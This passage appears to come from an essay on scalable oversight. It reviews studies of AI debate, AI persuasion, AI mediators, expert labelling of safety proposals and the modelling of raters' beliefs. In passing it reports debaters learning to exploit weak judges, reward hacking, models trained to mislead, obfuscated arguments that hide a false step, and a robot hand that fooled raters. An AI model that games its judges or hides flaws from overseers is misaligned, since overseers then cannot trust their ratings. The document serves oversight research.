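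In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it concentrated on exploratory research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of about 100 words for each. Judges recruited online picked a statement before the debate and again after it. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

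For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, which the researchers had assigned to defend one of the two statements.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

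These figures measure accuracy, since the researchers knew which statements were true. The gains for a single judge and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. The votes came from regrouping answers that judges had already given. But guessing would be right half the time, and a judge who had read a debate was still wrong on about two questions in five.

The judges' confidence helped to identify which judgements were more likely to be correct. Across the debate and group conditions, 61.3% of judgements after a debate were correct. Among judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but these made up only 28% of the judgements. A developer could train on the confident judgements alone.

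An earlier experiment found a smaller benefit on a subject where many people had made up their minds. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percentage points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3.

A single adviser is a weak baseline, however. If the adviser defends the false answer half the time and judges always believe it, they will be right half the time. A chatbot normally gives the answer it rates most likely, which is often correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that used this stronger baseline. Judges who had extra assistance did no better overall than judges who simply consulted the model. The researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a modern model in which any oversight procedure had beaten such open consultation. Debate may therefore be most useful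 where a model has learned to mislead. Preference training can teach a model to do this, as Wen and colleagues found with their reading and programming tasks.

### A flaw that neither side can find

A debater must find a mistake before it can point it out. Suppose a model defends a false claim with a 200-step argument in which one step is wrong. Its opponent may have good evidence that the conclusion is false and still not know which step fails. If the judge has time to check only one step and the opponent has to pick it at random, the judge will miss the error 199 times out of 200. The judge could distrust every argument of that length, but then she would also reject correct ones.

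Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard a bad step can be to find, because specialists relied on the published false assertion in the 1986 proof for forty years. The theorem was true, so there was no evidence against it to make anyone look for an error. Carro and colleagues mention a 2025 design meant to reduce the problem, in which one model proves a claim piece by piece and the other estimates how likely the pieces are to hold, but the work on it is theoretical.

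Carro and colleagues' debates allowed about 300 words a side, which left little room for such arguments. Their debaters also were not trained to win debates, whereas the 2018 proposal was to train debaters on the judge's decisions. Evidence on the effects of such training is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 project in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In another project, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

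Oversight also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the models and the judge widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to assign rewards during training, cites a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a fixed gap in ability, but all four rates fell as the supervised system became stronger.

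### Persuasion by quantity

Debate also requires judges who can tell a good case from a merely persuasive one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours, and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved participants' views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7.

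The advantage seems to come from quantity. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

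None of the participants heard from an opponent, so the study doesn't show that debate fails. If anything, it supports giving raters an opponent. Two copies of the same model are equally persuasive, so persuasive skill gives neither an advantage. The human debaters' defeat also suggests that the opponent should be another model, since a person answering in 54 words could not keep up with 37 claims. But a judge who can't recognize a false claim must rely on the opponent to identify it and then decide whether to believe the opponent, which may be the one lying. A word limit like Carro and colleagues' is probably sensible, because it keeps the number of claims closer to what a person can follow.

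The effect on people's views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. This is little help in rating work, because a rater gives her verdict as soon as she finishes reading.

### A mediator that searches for agreement

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, uses a language model as a mediator. Each member of a group writes down an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age. The model drafts several statements that the group might accept, and a reward model predicts how strongly the members would endorse them. Members then criticize a draft, and the system revises it. The procedure serves Habermas's condition of equal participation, since a shy member's written opinion goes into the draft along with everyone else's.

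In what *Habermolt* (2026) describes as a large British study, participants compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the machine's statements, and that these took account of dissenting views rather than just appealing to the majority. This is a moderate advantage over an even split, but it measures only preference. Nobody scored the statements for truth, and it isn't obvious how anybody could on a question like the voting age.

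*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) states that the machine's aim is to maximize collective endorsement, so it was not meant to find out facts. The paper also points out that the machine does not inform participants and presupposes that they are already informed. If five people who all believe that antibiotics shorten colds used it to write advice for their neighbours, the statement with the highest predicted endorsement would recommend antibiotics for colds.

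Naming such a system after Habermas is odd, because the machine selects text for the approval it is likely to win, as preference training does, and a member may accept the final draft just because it is vague enough to offend nobody. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a related criticism by Volpe (2025), who argues that Habermas never wanted discussions organized around reaching consensus, and that optimizing for it may undermine participants' autonomy. Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that choosing a target, training data and a method of combining opinions already builds in a view of what deliberation is for.

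These objections matter less if the question is what a group should do. Habermas kept ideal agreement as his definition of moral rightness, so a good mediator might help people approach such agreement. But the reply to the endorsement objection is about truth, so the machine's success does not support it.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) later suggested that "common ground" can include an agreed account of where a group disagrees. This would be more useful for factual questions because it would show the group what to look up next. For example, members might agree that colds clear up by themselves but disagree about whether antibiotics speed this up.

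Habermolt instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It is meant to address a limit of AI mediators, which can combine thousands of opinions but still need people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Using representatives saves people effort but adds an approximation, because a representative's acceptance of a statement stands in for acceptance by the person it represents.

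### What an expert's label is worth

Putnam's later view was that good conditions for judging depend on the claim, and for technical claims they surely include expertise. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied expert judgement of proposals for AI safety research, to find out whether AI models can tell good proposals from bad ones. A proposal might, for instance, describe an experiment on whether a model that observes the system monitoring it gets better at evading that system. Nobody can look up whether this is a good idea, and running the experiment might not settle the question, because much of the experiment's value depends on what future systems turn out to be like.

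Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 model-written proposals. Each proposal received independent scores from 1 to 5 from four researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. After they capped how often a proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each.

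The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of these labels. The others scored close to the 50% that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would match 77%.

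Baig and colleagues call the 77% accuracy, but it is a rate of agreement. They estimated it by counting how often scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label favoured the same proposal as the label. They explain that for such tasks "we have to use human judgment as ground truth".

Suppose, as with InstructGPT's raters, that each pair contains a better proposal and every expert independently picks it with probability $q$. The observed rate then requires

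$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

This equation has two solutions, $q \approx 0.87$ and $q \approx 0.13$, so experts who are right 87% of the time agree with each other exactly as often as experts who are wrong 87% of the time. The second solution seems absurd for a whole field but could hold for a particular kind of proposal, such as one using a fashionable method that will turn out not to work. The equation also assumes that the experts' errors are independent, but people who trained in the same few programmes may well make the same errors.

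Even on the favourable solution, a model that always picked the better proposal would match only 87% of the labels, and one that had also learned the experts' mistakes could score higher.

Talking to a colleague did not generally bring researchers closer to people who had been in a different conversation. Across all levels of confidence, agreement with outside researchers was 53% before discussion and 49% after. The headline increase from 53% to 68% compares all labels before discussion with only the strongly confident labels after it. Discussion does seem to have made strong confidence a better sign of agreement, since strongly confident labels matched those of outsiders 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after.

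The transcripts of those discussions are more informative about ideal conditions than the percentages are. In 32% of cases, the researchers disagreed because one had misread the proposal, both found it confusing, or one didn't know of earlier work. More time and better sources should remove such disagreements. Each researcher had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

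Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Experiments might eventually resolve those. But 21% arose because the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and more evidence about the proposals would not necessarily change those weights. Even ideal inquiry may not lead the experts to a single verdict in these cases.

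When results are available, researchers can check whether an expert was right. Baig and colleagues mention other projects that measure research judgement by how experiments later turned out. By this measure, a model can disagree with the experts and still count as correct.

### Working out what the rater believed

These procedures all try to improve the rater's verdict, whereas Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to accept it as it is and interpret it better. Their starting example is a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the raters approved. Ordinary training rewards what the hand actually did. If the developers knew that the raters believed they were seeing a grasp, they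 could conclude that the raters approve of grasping and reward that instead.

In Lang and Forré's theory, a rater judges behaviour by its features. Let $r_i$ be how much she values feature $i$, $b_i$ how strongly she believes the feature is present, and $f_i$ how strongly it is actually present. Then

$$\text{her score} = \sum_i b_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{value to her} = \sum_i f_i r_i$$

The developer sees her scores, knows her beliefs, solves for the values $r_i$, and then calculates what each answer is really worth to her.

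Suppose a rater scores answers for accuracy and warmth, and mistakenly believes that antibiotics shorten colds. She gives 4 points to a warm answer that says they do. This shows only that accuracy and warmth are together worth 4 points to her. She might value accuracy and be wrong about the drugs, or she might just like warmth. She then gives 3 points to an answer that correctly names the capital of France. She considers this answer accurate but not warm, so accuracy is worth 3 points to her and warmth is worth 1.

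| Answer | Features she believes it has | Her score | Features it has | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, says antibiotics help | Accuracy, warmth | 4 | Warmth | 1 |
| Plain, says they don't help | Neither | 0 | Accuracy | 3 |
| Plain, names the capital of France | Accuracy | 3 | Accuracy | 3 |

Training on her scores would favour the warm answer, while training on the corrected values would favour the correct one. Without the question about France, the developer could not have told the two explanations apart. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about the answers she sees vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

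In a way, this correction comes closer to ideal endorsement than the other procedures do, because it estimates how a rater would score an answer if she knew the facts about it. But it still estimates her preferences. If she had valued warmth at 3 and accuracy at 1, the warm answer would have stayed ahead after the correction.

The assumptions are also demanding. In the basic theory, the developer must know which features the rater thinks in, how far each is actually present in every answer, and what she believes when she reads it. Her values must add up as the formulas specify, and the developer must have her scores as exact numbers, although raters usually only choose between answers. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can model a person's beliefs this precisely. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent everything the exact one could, and suggest building it from the internal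 states of a large AI model, which may already contain the features people use. Their work is theoretical, so they report no measured gain in accuracy or agreement.

The defender's greatest difficulty is filling in the column of features the answers actually have. Someone has to record that the warm answer is inaccurate, and a rater who believes it is accurate can't do that. In Lang and Forré's example, a rater may be unable to tell whether an attempted proof has the feature "correct". A language model might fill in the column better, particularly since preference training can change what a model says while leaving its information intact. But then the correction is only as good as the model's knowledge of medicine, and the rater contributes only her values.

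### Do the judges meet at the same answer?

Peirce held that the facts lead investigators to agree, wherever they start. This suggests a stricter test than counting agreement, which is to give the same debates to judges who start with a true belief and judges who start with a false one, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

Carro and colleagues ran this test on AI judges by instructing them to hold one belief or the other. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges that started with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those that started with the false one, so the same debates moved the two groups slightly further apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges that started with the false belief did better, improving from 3.5% to 20.2%, but were still far from convergence. The judges may partly have been following their instructions, so people with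 sincere beliefs might be easier to persuade.

Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 then discussed the debates. Judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority, so the panels came closer to agreement, but they were right about half the time both before and after discussion. When the researchers required a consensus, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had started with the true belief. Larger panels of different models did benefit from discussion, which suggests that judges need to differ in more than their opinion on the question.

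Discussions among people were less harmful, but they didn't help. In the human groups, 63.0% of judges were right after reading a debate, and 62.2% were right after then discussing it for three to ten minutes. Developers who want accurate labels would probably do better to let raters read a debate and vote without conferring.

Debate has brought human judges' verdicts closer to the truth on questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Developers need it most on questions whose answers nobody knows. It is reasonable to expect some of the benefit to carry over, just as we trust a thermometer between the temperatures at which it has been checked. But a thermometer is reliable partly because nothing adjusts the water to produce a particular reading, whereas training puts a model under pressure to produce whatever persuades its judges.

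Developers can hide questions with known answers among the others throughout training to check whether the procedure is making raters agree more without making them more accurate.
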